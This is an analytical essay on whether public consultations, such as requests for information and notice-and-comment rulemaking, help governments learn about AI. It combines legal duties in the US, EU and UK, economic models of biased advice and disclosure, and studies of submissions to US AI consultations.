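# Do Public Consultations Help Governments Learn About AI?

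## What a consultation is, and how learning differs from influence and capture

A public consultation is an organised request by a public body for outside views or information before it decides something. Governments consult on school closures, air pollution and welfare benefits, and they now often consult on how to use artificial intelligence (AI) in their own offices, which rules to write for it and which existing rules to drop. Consultation has two usual justifications. The democratic one is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. The other is that outsiders know things that officials do not, so an agency that asks first should decide better.

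It is unclear whether the second justification holds for AI, which is a harder case than most subjects. The companies that build AI systems know how they trained them, what their internal tests found and what went wrong with customers. Officials mostly know only what those companies publish or agree to tell them. An agency that wants to understand the technology therefore has to ask incumbents, meaning established firms and trade bodies with a large stake in the current market or rules. The technology also changes during a consultation, so a firm's account of what AI systems can do may be wrong by the time an agency acts on it, even if it was accurate when the firm sent it.

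### The instruments, from first question to final text

An agency often begins with a request for information (RFI), a published list of questions that it usually issues before proposing a rule. In the EU and the UK, the common name is a call for evidence. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, recommends RFIs in *Public Engagement in Rulemaking* (2018) as a way to find out whether a problem exists, gauge its size, and compare ways to deal with it. RFIs are cheap to run and can attract many comments. One on AI in clinical care, which closed in February 2026, received 7,330, according to *Request for Information* (2025) in the Federal Register, the US government's daily journal of official notices.

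A serious weakness of open RFIs on AI is that they can discourage developers from sharing confidential information. In its *Request for Information (RFI)* (2026) on its AI strategy, the Social Security Administration gave respondents 45 days and six pages, and told them to leave out any proprietary information they did not want made public. Officials preparing a national plan for AI research asked for similar omissions in the Federal Register (2025) because they might post the replies online. Yet unpublished test results and records of failures are much of what an agency would want from a developer. An open RFI is better suited to collecting opinions, public facts and complaints.

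The wording of the question also affects what a government learns. When the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy (2025) asked which federal rules "unnecessarily hinder" AI, it was bound to hear about rules that get in firms' way. People who thought a rule was missing, or that a burdensome one prevented harm, had to raise the point without being asked.

A listening session is a meeting at which officials hear from invited or registered participants. Officials can ask follow-up questions, which they cannot do with a letter, and participants can challenge one another on the spot. ACUS notes that people sometimes shift their positions once they understand others' concerns. Meetings also let an agency seek out people who never read the Federal Register, whereas an RFI may reach only those who were likely to take part anyway. The drawback is that often no full published record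 exists, although ACUS advises agencies to write a summary and consider recording the session.

Stakeholder partnerships are longer-lasting arrangements, such as a consortium or working group, through which outside organisations advise or work with an agency. The Department of Energy's *Request for Information (RFI) on Partnerships for Transformational Artificial Intelligence Models* (2025), for example, concerned a planned public-private consortium to curate the department's scientific data. Partners can share data, run joint tests and show officials how their engineers work, which they could not do by letter. They also get repeated chances to shape how officials see the problem.

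If the agency decides to regulate, it publishes a draft. Under the US "notice and comment" procedure, the agency takes comments on this draft, called a proposed rule, and must consider them before it issues the final rule. The notice and the comments go into a public file called a docket. People can now respond to specific wording, so this stage is good for finding mistakes, hidden costs and side effects, but less good for changing an agency's basic approach. Sant'Ambrogio and Staszewski, in *Democratizing Rule Development*, argue that agencies generally most need outside information, and are most open to alternatives, before the draft appears.

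An agency can receive many comments and still learn little from them. *Sidelining the Public* (Bernstein, Staszewski and Wagner, 2026) cites a study of about 500,000 comments on a controversial environmental rule, fewer than 1 percent of which reportedly contained anything original. Mass comment campaigns, in which a group gets many people to send identical or nearly identical comments, can produce totals like that. Bernstein and colleagues think such campaigns probably have limited effect, since agencies sort comments by content and do not count them as votes.

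Any effect of a consultation should show in the final text, but US courts limit how far that text can depart from the proposal. A final rule has to be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, a doctrine that the Department of Transportation (2024) describes as balancing an agency's freedom to respond to comments against fair notice to everyone else. An agency that learns from the comments that its whole approach was wrong may therefore have to publish a new proposal and start again, which gives it a reason to prefer lessons that require only small changes at this stage.

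### What agencies owe the people they consult

The US duties are strongest for proposed rules. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 obliges agencies to consider comments, and in 2015, in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers*, the Supreme Court said they must also respond to "significant" ones. *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments* (Levin, 2025) explains that courts usually consider a comment significant if it is relevant and the agency would have to change the rule if it accepted the point. Agencies may ignore comments that are obscure, purely speculative or buried in a long advocacy document. Courts can disagree about whether a comment requires a response. One federal appeals court held that the Treasury had answered a land conservancy's comment on a tax rule too briefly, while another held that the same comment had needed no answer.

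An agency can satisfy this duty by explaining why it disagrees. But because the agency could be sued, a well-aimed comment can still have a lot of influence, even if the agency learns nothing from it. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court halted an air-pollution plan because the Environmental Protection Agency had not properly answered an objection about the plan's cost-effectiveness. The four dissenting justices wrote that only one comment in a large set had raised the point, and ambiguously at best. Levin argues that the duty is worthwhile on balance because it makes decisions better informed and more careful, but uses the case to illustrate its drawbacks.

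Most RFIs carry no such duty. ACUS says agencies "should" explain how the replies shaped any later proposal, but an agency that doesn't faces no penalty. The Social Security Administration described its AI request as "for planning purposes only". In the Federal Register notice, the officials behind the research plan reserved the right to reuse replies without attribution, which makes it hard to trace a sentence in the plan to its source. Bernstein and colleagues describe RFIs, listening sessions and similar efforts as mostly voluntary and ad hoc, and so dependent on whoever holds office. A 2023 executive order that pushed agencies to consult more widely lasted until the first week of the second Trump administration.

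Agencies can skip the comment stage for binding rules too, if they find "good cause" to think it impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. In *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, counted 1,177 major rules between January 2013 and January 2025. Agencies had issued 128 of them, about one in nine, without a prior proposal. Of those 128, 55 responded to COVID-19. Outside the pandemic years, agencies issued between two and ten major rules a year without a prior proposal.

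Of the 128 rules, 116 were "interim final" rules, which an agency issues before taking comments. Agencies invited comments on all but one of the 116. But 64 had no later final rule that GAO could use to assess whether the agency had addressed the comments.

These figures show that most major rules went through notice and comment, at least up to January 2025. That may no longer be true. In April 2025 a presidential memorandum directed agencies to finalise certain repeals without notice and comment wherever the good-cause exception allows it. GAO's data end before then, and GAO says the longer-term effect is not yet known.

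In the EU, the Treaty on European Union obliges the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to carry out "broad consultations with parties concerned". Under the Commission's own Better Regulation rules, a public consultation normally runs for 12 weeks. In April 2026 the Commission changed those rules with *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026). *Deregulating Better Regulation* (2026), a Verfassungsblog article by the legal scholar Alberto Alemanno, describes how the changes affect consultation. The Commission now commits to consulting the public only once per initiative. If it has already run a call for evidence, it may shorten the 12-week consultation by up to six weeks. In cases it classes as urgent, it can rely on a call for evidence alone, and in the most extreme of these it can waive consultation.

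The Commission presents the shorter period as relief for tired stakeholders. Alemanno objects that it favours organisations with enough staff to answer in any format and on any timetable. The Commission's own call for evidence on the reform gives some indication of who responds. It ran for four weeks, from 7 January to 4 February, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches consultation on how to make EU legislation easier* (2026). The Commission counted 288 submissions, including 122 from business associations and companies, 65 from non-governmental organisations, and 11 from academic or research institutions. This single exercise cannot show that the short window caused the imbalance, because there is no 12-week version to compare it with.

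UK law starts from a different place: there is no general duty to consult. One can arise from a statute, from a promise or settled practice, or because a failure to consult would be conspicuously unfair. When a public body does consult on a proposal, judges apply four principles named after *Gunning*, a 1985 case about school closures, which the Court of Appeal's *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v Eveleigh and others* (2023) restates:

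- the proposal must still be at a formative stage;
- the body must give enough reasons for people to respond intelligently;
- people must have adequate time;
- the body must conscientiously take the responses into account.

Judges enforce the *Gunning* principles. In the High Court's *Clifford v SSWP* (2025), on a 2023 consultation about disability benefits, the judge found emails in which civil servants had warned that the planned timetable would not comply with them. The charity CPAG records in *R (on the application of Clifford) v Secretary of State* that he declared the consultation unlawful, partly because the department had not adequately explained its proposals or given people enough time.

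The *Gunning* principles do not apply while a department is only gathering information. *Eveleigh* concerned a survey of disabled people that the government ran before writing its disability strategy. Claimants complained that they could not respond meaningfully to a strategy they had not seen. The Court of Appeal ruled that the principles did not apply because no strategy existed yet, so there was no concrete proposal. One of the judges added that courts should not "award marks out of ten for the design of a survey". The principles probably also do not apply to a UK call for evidence that comes before any proposal. Researchers face a further problem because a UK authority does not have to publish every submission it receives.

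On both sides of the Atlantic, then, obligations are lightest when officials are still working out what the problem is. If Sant'Ambrogio and Staszewski are right, that is also when officials have the most to learn. Even the stronger obligations concern fair procedure and reasoned explanation. Judges can check whether an agency answered a comment or allowed enough time, but they do not ask whether its staff understood AI any better afterwards.

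### Three things that can look the same

Learning is a change in what an agency knows or believes that makes its picture of the technology more accurate. Influence is a change in a decision that a participant causes, whether or not the agency learned anything. Regulatory capture is the steering of regulation away from the public interest and towards a regulated industry by that industry's own action. (Legal scholars also speak of information capture, in which a participant gains control over a decision through the volume or complexity of what it submits.)

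Learning, influence and capture are hard to tell apart from outside the agency, as a hypothetical case shows. An agency proposes that developers of medical AI report any serious malfunction within 24 hours. A large developer asks for 72 hours, and the agency adopts that deadline in the final rule.

Suppose the developer had attached its logs of 200 past malfunctions, and the engineers' first-day reports had named the wrong cause in most of them. Agency staff had not known this. They checked hospital records, found the same pattern and concluded that very early reports would mislead doctors. The agency would have learned something, and the developer would also have had influence.

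Now suppose staff had already known about the first-day errors and accepted them for the sake of speed. The developer threatened to sue, and the agency's lawyers agreed to 72 hours to avoid a year in court. The developer would have influenced the decision without the agency learning anything.

Suppose instead that the developer had sent no logs, but its trade body and a dozen business partners had repeated the objection and its executives had met officials nine times. If the agency had then given way, even though its own records showed patients coming to harm on the second and third days, that would be capture.

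The draft is word for word the same in all three versions, and so is the final rule. Comparing only those two documents shows that the firm got what it asked for, but this doesn't establish either capture or learning, since firms are sometimes right. Learning can also leave the text unchanged. Staff might study the logs, believe them, and still keep the 24-hour limit because a fast warning gets a faulty system switched off even if it gives the wrong cause. If a firm shows an agency only the logs that suit it, officials may feel better informed but have a less accurate picture than before, in which case they have not learned by the definition above.

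### Three tests

*Did the submissions contain something the agency lacked?* A docket shows only what people sent, so a reader also needs evidence of what officials already knew, from the agency's earlier publications, its internal papers or the testimony of its staff. A short letter from a nurse may pass this test if it tells the agency something new, while a detailed, expert submission may fail if the agency already had everything in it.

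The test for learning is whether the agency's analysis or text changed because of a comment. The test includes analysis because an agency can learn something without changing the rule. It requires the comment to have caused the change, which rules out coincidences, such as a change the agency had already planned or a new minister ordered. An acknowledgement, meaning an agency's mention of a comment, is not enough by itself, because US agencies have a legal reason to mention significant comments whether or not those comments changed anyone's mind.

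One test of learning is whether the agency changed its position because of the evidence or because of the sender's influence. Ideally, one would compare how the agency treated the same evidence from a small charity and from a large company. That is rarely possible with AI, because the most influential organisations are often the only ones with the evidence. The next best sign is that staff checked a claim against another source or asked for the underlying data before acting on it, or that they rejected other claims from the same sender when the evidence was weak.

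## Theory: when an agency can learn from parties with a stake

When an agency consults a firm, it takes advice from a party that knows more than it does and has different interests. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s. In their models, how much the agency learns depends mainly on how far its interests differ from the firm's and whether it can check what the firm tells it.

### Advice that officials cannot check

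Officials cannot check some of what developers tell them about AI, such as a forecast of what next year's systems will do or a warning that a rule would drive research abroad. Economists call such messages "cheap talk", because a false one is as easy to send as a true one. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model.

In the earlier example of the medical AI developer, the agency has to set a deadline for reporting malfunctions. The possible deadlines run from 0, which means at once, to 1, which means 100 hours. The developer knows which deadline, θ, would be best for the public. The agency doesn't, and thinks θ is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale. If the agency sets the deadline at a, its loss is (a − θ)² and the developer's loss is (a − θ − b)². The developer's bias, b, is how much longer than θ it always wants the deadline to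 be. If b = 0.1, for example, it wants a deadline ten hours longer than θ. Both sides know b.

In this situation, a developer would not keep reporting exactly what it knows. If the agency believed any number it heard, a developer that knew the answer was 0.5 would say 0.6. An agency that expected this would subtract 0.1, so the developer would say 0.7, and soon the agency could learn nothing from the numbers.

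A rough statement can still be credible, though. Suppose the developer can say only "below 0.3" or "above 0.3". The agency's best response is to pick the middle of the stated range, so 0.15 or 0.65. A developer that knows the answer is 0.2 would like the agency to pick 0.3. It tells the truth and says "below", because 0.15 is closer to 0.3 than 0.65 is. If the answer is 0.35, it wants 0.45, and the truthful "above" gets it closer. If the answer is exactly 0.3, it wants 0.4, which is halfway between the two outcomes, so it does not care which it gets. The cut-off must have this property, or the developer would have a reason to lie about some answers. In general, the cut-off is 1/2 − 2b.

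With no advice the agency would set 0.5, and its expected squared error would be 1/12, or 0.083. With the rough statement the error is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or 0.031. So the agency removes more than 60 percent of its error by listening to a firm that it knows to be biased. The same calculation for other values of b gives this:

| Bias b | What the developer can credibly say | Expected squared error |
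|---|---|---|
| 0 | The exact value | 0 |
| 0.05 | Below 0.13, between 0.13 and 0.47, or above 0.47 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | Below or above 0.3 | 0.031 |
| 0.2 | Below or above 0.1 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | Nothing | 0.083 |

The ranges get wider towards the developer's preferred end of the scale. A report of "below 0.3" narrows the possibilities much more than a report of "above 0.3", so officials learn most when a developer says something against its own interest.

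How much the bias matters also depends on how unsure the agency is. Suppose officials already know that the best deadline lies within a 40-hour window. A ten-hour bias is now a quarter of that range, and they can learn nothing from what the developer says. An agency that knows very little can learn from a fairly biased firm, but a better-informed one needs a less biased adviser or some evidence. An agency therefore has reason to consult early, and not to expect much from further letters on a point that many have already covered.

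Distrust also hurts the developer. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of a graduate course at MIT, shows that the developer's expected loss is the agency's error plus b², so both sides prefer the most informative outcome available. A firm with b = 0.3 would gain on average if officials could believe it, but it can't make them believe it with words alone.

These figures are all best cases, because the model always has another equilibrium in which the firm's statements are random and the agency ignores them. The model also assumes that officials know the firm's bias, which is optimistic for a new industry whose profits depend on products that do not exist yet. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, found errors in the original proof of the main theorem and supplied a correct one, so the theorem still holds.

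An agency can sometimes avoid the bias by asking a party to compare two options that serve the party's interests equally well. In an example from Wolitzky's lecture, a seller has two goods and wants the buyer to take either one. The buyer has no reason to believe "my goods are excellent", but can believe "this one is the better of the two", because the seller earns the same from both. That comparison raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3, and both sides gain. Similarly, an agency might get a more honest answer by asking a developer which of two equally costly safety tests catches more faults than by asking whether testing is necessary. This stops working once the developer has a reason to prefer one answer.

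### Facts that a party can prove but can also withhold

Test logs, incident records and contracts are different from forecasts. A firm can leave them out of its submission, but it can't easily change what is in them. In Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, models of this kind, where people can withhold but not lie, stand beside the cheap-talk models as the two main approaches. (Kartik studies the ground between them, where a false statement is possible but costs something. Many real submissions probably belong there.)

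Withholding information can fail completely when the reader is sceptical. Suppose every developer has run the same diagnostic test, error rates are spread evenly from 0 to 10 percent, and officials know all this. If nobody published, officials would assume that each developer had the average rate of 5 percent, so every developer with a lower rate would publish. Officials would then assume that the silent developers averaged 7.5 percent, and those between 5 and 7.5 percent would publish too. This continues until officials assume that any developer still silent has the worst result, and they don't need the power to compel anyone to publish.

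Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, worked out when a decision-maker can depend on this kind of reasoning. If the decision-maker thinks strategically and knows which facts are relevant and what the parties want, even a single interested party may be enough. If the decision-maker is naive or poorly informed, even competition between parties is not generally enough. Opposed interests help because they reduce how much the decision-maker needs to know beforehand. As Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise the result, all the information is revealed if, whatever the truth is, some party wants it known.

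Officials who deal with AI often don't know which facts exist, and without that knowledge the argument weakens quickly. Suppose that in the example only half of the developers have run the test, and those that haven't cannot prove it. A silent developer may now have no result to disclose. Developers therefore disclose only error rates below about 5.9 percent. Officials treat any developer that stays silent as if its rate were 5.9, even if the true figure is 9. About two in five of the developers that ran the test can hide their results this way. If officials have never heard of the test, they infer nothing from silence, and every developer with a worse-than-average result can hide it.

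Rivalry between AI companies does not supply the opposition that Milgrom and Roberts had in mind, because two developers may compete for customers and still both want a longer reporting deadline. A patients' group wants a system's failures known, but the developer holds the logs. Outsiders can, however, tell officials what to ask for. If a hospital that bought the system, or an engineer who used to work on it, says that a certain log exists, officials can treat its absence from the developer's submission as a sign that it may be unfavorable. *Seeking Truth for Power*, an article in the Minnesota Law Review, describes the general problem that firms readily supply self-serving information, but regulators also need information that firms would rather not disclose.

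### Whether more advisers help

An agency that distrusts one firm will naturally ask several. In theory, it can even make two biased advisers honest by threatening that, if their accounts differ, it will choose an outcome both would hate. Wolitzky notes that such arrangements do not seem very robust. An agency that has to give reasons for its rules would also find it hard to carry out the threat.

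A less obvious problem is that a regulator can rationally listen to an incumbent and ignore entrants. *Regulating an Innovative Industry* (Callander and Li, 2024), which includes AI among its examples, shows this with a model. Several firms are developing products from a new technology, only the best product will make money, and a regulator decides whether to allow the technology. An entrant earns nothing if the regulator refuses, so it recommends approval whenever it would win the market, whatever the effect on society. The regulator therefore learns almost nothing from its advice. The incumbent has existing profits to lose and recommends approval only if it would earn more from the new technology, so its recommendation to approve is informative.

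But the incumbent also says "no" when the technology is good and a rival would win. If the technology is good, this happens half the time with two equally able firms and nine times in ten with ten. More competition therefore makes the incumbent's advice less useful, even though it makes the technology more valuable. A regulator who cares mostly about avoiding harm approves almost nothing.

Callander and Li use FM radio as an example. In the 1930s the incumbent, RCA, told the US communications regulator that FM would interfere with existing AM stations and with the new technology of television. Nobody could test these fears at the time, but the regulator cited them when it restricted FM. The restrictions delayed FM by well over a decade. This history fits the model, but regulatory capture would explain it about as well. The model also leaves out hard evidence and small trials, which are possible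 for many AI products, so it suits claims about large, irreversible effects better than claims about how often a chatbot gives wrong answers.

In Thordal-Le Quement's *The (Human) Sampler's Curses*, a decision-maker consults experts one after another without knowing which are biased. The biased experts imitate the honest ones to discourage the decision-maker from consulting more experts. As a result, the decision-maker can end up worse off when there are more experts to ask or when they are easier to consult.

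### Follow-up questions and repeated questions

Krishna and Morgan's *Cheap Talk* (2018) lists longer conversation as one way to get more information from a biased expert. Their earlier paper, *The art of conversation* (2004), shows that a face-to-face meeting followed by a written report can convey more information than a single message.

Wolitzky works through a version with the same ten-hour bias. The developer first says whether the best deadline is above or below 20 hours. If it says "above", the conversation randomly continues or ends. With probability 5/9 it continues, and the developer can add whether the best deadline is above or below 40 hours. With probability 4/9 it ends, and the agency sets a deadline of 60 hours, the middle of the remaining range.

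This helps because it makes lying risky. A developer that knows the answer is just under 20 hours would prefer the agency to settle on just under 30. If it falsely says "above" and the conversation continues, it can get 30. If the conversation ends, it gets 60, which is far longer than it wants. That risk is enough to make it tell the truth.

The expected squared error is 0.0300, compared with 0.0308 for the single message, so an elaborate conversation reduces the error by less than 3 percent. Conversation matters more when the bias is large. Chen, Goltsman and colleagues (2017) find in *Straight Talk* that a second round lets the agency learn something at biases up to about 0.35, rather than 0.25. They also find that further rounds help at intermediate biases, though only for the evenly spread, squared-loss case used here. They concede that most economists regard long cheap talk as "admirable,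 but knife-edge".

None of this supports sending the same questions to the same firms every year. The gain in these models comes from a structured exchange in which the developer does not know whether it will get a chance to say more. A firm whose knowledge and interests have not changed has every reason to repeat its last answer. Even real dialogue brings no gain in information in many circumstances, according to the summary of Krishna and Morgan's research project in the research grants database Grantome.

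Asking a firm again makes sense if the technology has changed, if officials have checked the previous answer and can confront the firm with what they found, or if they ask a narrower question. In *Dynamic Information Revelation in Cheap Talk* (Ivanov 2015), the decision-maker chooses a new test in each round, and the expert sees the result privately and reports it. A well-chosen sequence of tests keeps the expert honest throughout because the expert learns the truth only step by step. This approach would suit an AI agency that asks a developer to run tests nobody has run before, but not one that asks about results the developer has had for months.

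### Who finds it worth taking part

A serious comment on a technical rule takes lawyers, engineers and perhaps a new study, a cost we have ignored so far. Suppose a proposed rule would cost one firm 10 million dollars and save 100,000 people 100 dollars each. Each side has 10 million dollars at stake, and a good comment costs 50,000 dollars.

The comment is worth its cost to the firm if it raises the chance of defeating the rule by more than half a percentage point. It would never be worth it for any one of the 100,000 people, because it costs 500 times what that person could gain. Even a short letter, which takes an hour of time worth perhaps 20 dollars, would have to raise the chance of success by 20 percentage points. The group could fund an equally good comment for 50 cents each, but each person would benefit without paying and so has a reason to leave it to the others. Charities, unions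 and consumer groups partly overcome this problem, usually with a few staff covering many subjects.

The agency would then hear from only one side of an evenly balanced dispute, which is unfair and also limits what it can learn. The 100,000 people may know things the firm does not, such as what happened after an automated system wrongly rejected their claims. If they don't comment, officials get a one-sided picture even if everything in the firm's comment is true.

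Shutting the firm out may leave the agency with less information. Tai (2019), in *Harnessing Industry Influence*, points out that firms pay for studies because they hope to influence the agency's rules. An agency that insulates itself from that influence may write rules that follow the public interest more closely, but it also gives firms less reason to produce the information. Reiss (2014) similarly argues that close ties with industry can improve what an agency knows, and warns that a hostile relationship has drawbacks of its own. Both arguments are stronger for AI than for most subjects because developers hold so much of the evidence, though they are weaker where an agency can get the same evidence another way.

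### When there is too much to read

In the economists' models, more information never hurts, because reading it takes no time or effort. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, instead assumes that agency staff have limited time. US law obliges them to consider everything that participants submit on a proposed rule, and nobody has to keep a submission short or clear. Wagner calls this absence of limits "filter failure". Participants have strong incentives to send too much, since it costs them little compared with what they might gain.

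Information capture happens in stages. A well-funded party sends letters, memoranda, technical comments and petitions throughout the life of a rule, and staff struggle to keep up. As the record grows, smaller groups lack the resources to read it, let alone answer it, and they drop out. Their departure removes the scrutiny that would have exposed padding and weak claims. The remaining party can then win by outlasting its opponents, without persuading anyone.

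Unlike older ideas of capture, Wagner's account doesn't require officials to be friendly to the industry, because the process can wear down even staff who are determined to resist. Nor does it require the industry to intend capture. A company may send 2,000 pages because its lawyers want every argument on file in case of a lawsuit, but this burdens a charity with one analyst as much as a deliberate attempt to overwhelm it would. Agencies can create the same burden by burying a proposal in technical detail.

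The danger is greatest where rules are technical and hard to turn into a story for donors or journalists. Wagner mainly studies US pollution and toxics regulation, where much of the contact happened before the proposal appeared or after the final rule. AI rules look at least as vulnerable, although agencies face less legal pressure to read every response to a request for information (RFI). Simple filters also exist, such as the Social Security Administration's six-page limit. Wagner's proposals include having courts defer more to an agency when a balanced range of groups took part, appointing advocates for groups that didn't, and giving the agency's experts a period at the start to work without interest groups or the threat of litigation.

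To establish information capture, a researcher would need to show that people dropped out because of the burden and that the rule changed as a result. The length of submissions alone is weak evidence, since the subject may be complicated and absent groups may have no objection.

### What a charge of capture has to prove

In 2013, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter set a demanding standard for any claim of capture. The person making the claim should first say what the public interest requires, specifically enough that evidence could prove them wrong. They should then show that policy moved away from the public interest and towards what the industry wanted. Finally, they should show that the industry acted to bring about this shift and plausibly caused a good part of it.

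By this standard, as with the 72-hour deadline, a rule that matches an industry's wishes does not show that the industry has captured the regulator. In Callander and Li's model, for example, an honest regulator may side with the incumbent because nobody else's advice is credible.

The standard for proving capture is hard to meet for AI. People disagree about what the public interest requires, often because they disagree about how dangerous the technology is, and industry meetings leave few records. Failure to prove capture is therefore weak evidence that none occurred. Capture and learning may also occur together. *Regulatory capture and quality* (2017) presents a model in which a politician does best to appoint an official who starts out more opposed to the industry than the politician is, but whom industry can win over with information that improves the rule.

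### Predictions to test

These theories disagree about what should turn up in dockets, drafts and meeting records.

- If the cheap-talk models are right, officials should give little weight to predictable complaints and more to statements against the sender's interest. An agency that adopts firms' unsupported forecasts as readily as their admissions is not reading them as the models assume.
- Requests for a named test or record should bring in more new facts than open questions do. So should a consultation in which someone with opposed interests knows what evidence exists.
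- Follow-up questions and new tests should change an agency's analysis more often than another round of the same questions. Where the technology and the questions have stayed the same, the same organisations should send much the same answers.
- Participation should track the stake of each organisation and not the total stake of everyone affected. The imbalance should grow as the subject gets more technical.
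- Under information capture, smaller groups should leave as the record grows, and rules should then move towards those who stayed, even at agencies with no sympathy for them. Counts of whose submissions an agency cites can test part of this, but they cannot show why the others left.

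## What submissions to US AI consultations contain

On 6 February 2025, the White House published a request for information on the AI Action Plan, a statement of the Trump administration's priorities for AI. The replies are the best-studied submissions on AI, and at least four groups of researchers have coded or read them. Other researchers have studied a 2023 consultation on AI accountability and a larger collection of AI dockets.

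### Who writes, and who makes proposals

Individuals sent 9,313 of the 10,068 published replies on the Action Plan, or about 93 percent. The count comes from *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), by the Institute for Progress, a think tank that sorted the replies with AI. More than 90 percent of the individual replies were very short and negative, with no substantive proposal. About 95 percent dealt with AI and copyright. Around 40 percent were anonymous or used an obvious pseudonym, so officials would have struggled to ask the writers for details.

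Most of the detailed proposals came from organisations. The think tank IFP picked out 721 replies from organisations and extracted 4,784 recommendations from them, an average of between six and seven each. These replies were 7 percent of the total but supplied all the recommendations in IFP's count, partly because IFP treated replies from organisations as the ones likely to contain policy ideas. If slightly under 10 percent of the replies from individuals were more than short complaints, as many as 900 people may have written something of substance, compared with 721 organisations.

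Whether a submission counts as substantive depends heavily on who is judging. In *The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard Kennedy School working paper, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model to discard replies that were unserious, off-topic or too vague. This removed 485 replies, about 5 percent of the total. A two-line letter accusing AI companies of stealing an illustrator's work would probably pass this test because it expresses an opinion about policy, but it contains no proposal an official could adopt.

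The Harvard team divided the remaining 9,583 replies into 16 from "Big Tech", 249 from "Small Tech" (including venture capital firms) and 9,318 from "Civil Society". The civil society group includes private individuals, industry associations and companies outside technology, such as PepsiCo and JPMorgan Chase, so its size does not show how many campaigners replied.

Individuals also submitted most of the comments in the 2023 consultation on AI accountability run by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department. *Where are the good policy ideas?*, an analysis by the AI company Imbue, classified about 1,450 comments: 1,262 from individuals, 76 from non-profits, 52 from corporations, 31 from industry groups and 27 from academic groups. Non-profits and academic groups together submitted more comments than corporations and industry groups,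 by 103 to 83.

Few people reply when a consultation has no obvious bearing on their income. A related 2025 request about the national plan for AI research drew 333 replies, according to NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research and published both sets of replies. This fits the theory that people take part when they have a lot at stake. Illustrators who fear for their income have a reason to write about copyright, but hardly anyone outside research has a similar reason to write about research priorities.

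### What organisations ask for

The White House asked for priority actions to include in its plan, so organisations mostly sent requests. IFP found that the most common topics were standards and regulation, infrastructure, and data and intellectual property. Infrastructure accounted for 1,129 recommendations, many of them about power supply, permits and chip factories. *AI in every home*, by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, covers the 755 replies that did not come from individuals. It reports frequent calls for AI education, more energy, a national privacy law and rules for high-risk uses. Many organisations also supported the voluntary framework for managing AI risks published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

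The companies that build the most advanced systems concentrated on infrastructure, deregulation and international engagement. The think tank IFP found that they avoided ethics, civil rights and evidence of risks compared with other organisations. Evidence of risks covered 605 recommendations, such as those on standard safety tests and the reporting of malfunctions. These companies probably hold more evidence about the risks of their systems than anyone else. Firms that can withhold unfavourable facts would be expected to avoid this topic, but the avoidance is only weak evidence that these companies withheld any, because IFP coded what organisations wanted the government to do, not what they disclosed.

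The Harvard team also read 45 replies closely, including all 16 from Big Tech. OpenAI, Meta and Google wanted federal law to override state AI laws. Venture capital firms were more hostile to regulation, and Andreessen Horowitz argued against guardrails for harms that had not yet happened. Microsoft and IBM put more weight on public trust, but preferred voluntary standards. By contrast, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights asked for legally enforceable audits for bias, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation wanted public comment on the AI tools that government buys.

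The large AI companies disagreed about whether to restrict the spread of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. Meta, which promotes open models, opposed export controls on weights, while Anthropic wanted them for some models. Disagreements like this can help officials because each company has a reason to point out what the other leaves out. The companies would be less helpful on state laws, where the main objections came from outside the industry.

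Many companies' recommendations matched what they sell. Amazon promoted its cloud service for top-secret work. CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, warned that AI had given unskilled attackers the abilities of nation states. Anthropic called for investment in energy and forecast that training a single frontier model would need about five gigawatts of power by 2027. These interests don't make the claims false, but officials could not check Anthropic's forecast when they received it, and the company had a reason to make the number large because it wanted more power stations.

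One request was partly against its sender's interest. Carvão and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying that the government should require developers, including Anthropic, to test their systems if there is evidence of critical national security risks. Testing costs money, so this request deserves more weight than one for permits or subsidies. It isn't conclusive, because a company that already runs such tests may lose less from the requirement than its rivals would.

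The Harvard team also had the model give each reply two of six labels, such as "Accelerationist" or "Safety Advocate". Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo agreed on about 99 percent of organisation types but only about 85 percent of these labels. The labels also depend on how a reply is framed. The team instructed the model to choose "National Security Hawk" if a reply emphasised American leadership in international competition. But NITRD describes the request as being about sustaining "America's AI dominance", so a company could get this label by repeating the government's language, whatever it thought about defence.

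The corporate letters to NTIA in 2023 resembled one another even more closely. Twenty corporations used the phrase "risk-based" to describe regulation, and only one of them, Imbue, opposed the idea. Just over half of the corporations mentioned NIST. When many letters make the same request, officials learn that it is popular with companies, but little else beyond what the first letter said.

According to the same analysis, many corporate proposals did not identify the harm they were meant to prevent. That would be a serious gap in a consultation about accountability, because officials cannot tell whether an audit would work without knowing what it should catch. Imbue is not neutral, though, because it argues that making companies responsible for the harm their products cause works better than requiring audits. A reader with the opposite view might rate the same letters more favorably.

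### What individuals add

For *The need for trust*, Imbue used a language model to analyze the roughly 1,200 individual comments to NTIA. Asking the model to list each writer's concerns was unreliable, so the analysts switched to yes-or-no questions. They compared the model's answers with those of colleagues and of paid or volunteer readers recruited online, and rewrote questions that caused confusion. For example, they split a question about loss of privacy and misuse of data into two because the combined question gave less reliable answers.

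Three quarters of the commenters wanted AI regulation. They worried most about intellectual property and their own incomes, and much less often mentioned deepfakes, discrimination or systems with the wrong values. About two thirds described harm to some group of people, but only 9 percent described harm to themselves.

Nine percent is still about 110 people, twice the number of corporations that commented. Their accounts could be some of the most useful material in the docket, because a company has little reason to volunteer a case in which its product hurt someone. An official would need to check each account, perhaps by asking for a contract or a rejection letter. The official could not use the comments to estimate how common such harm is, because the commenters were far from a random sample. Artists made up 21 percent of the individual commenters but only 1.6 percent of the US workforce.

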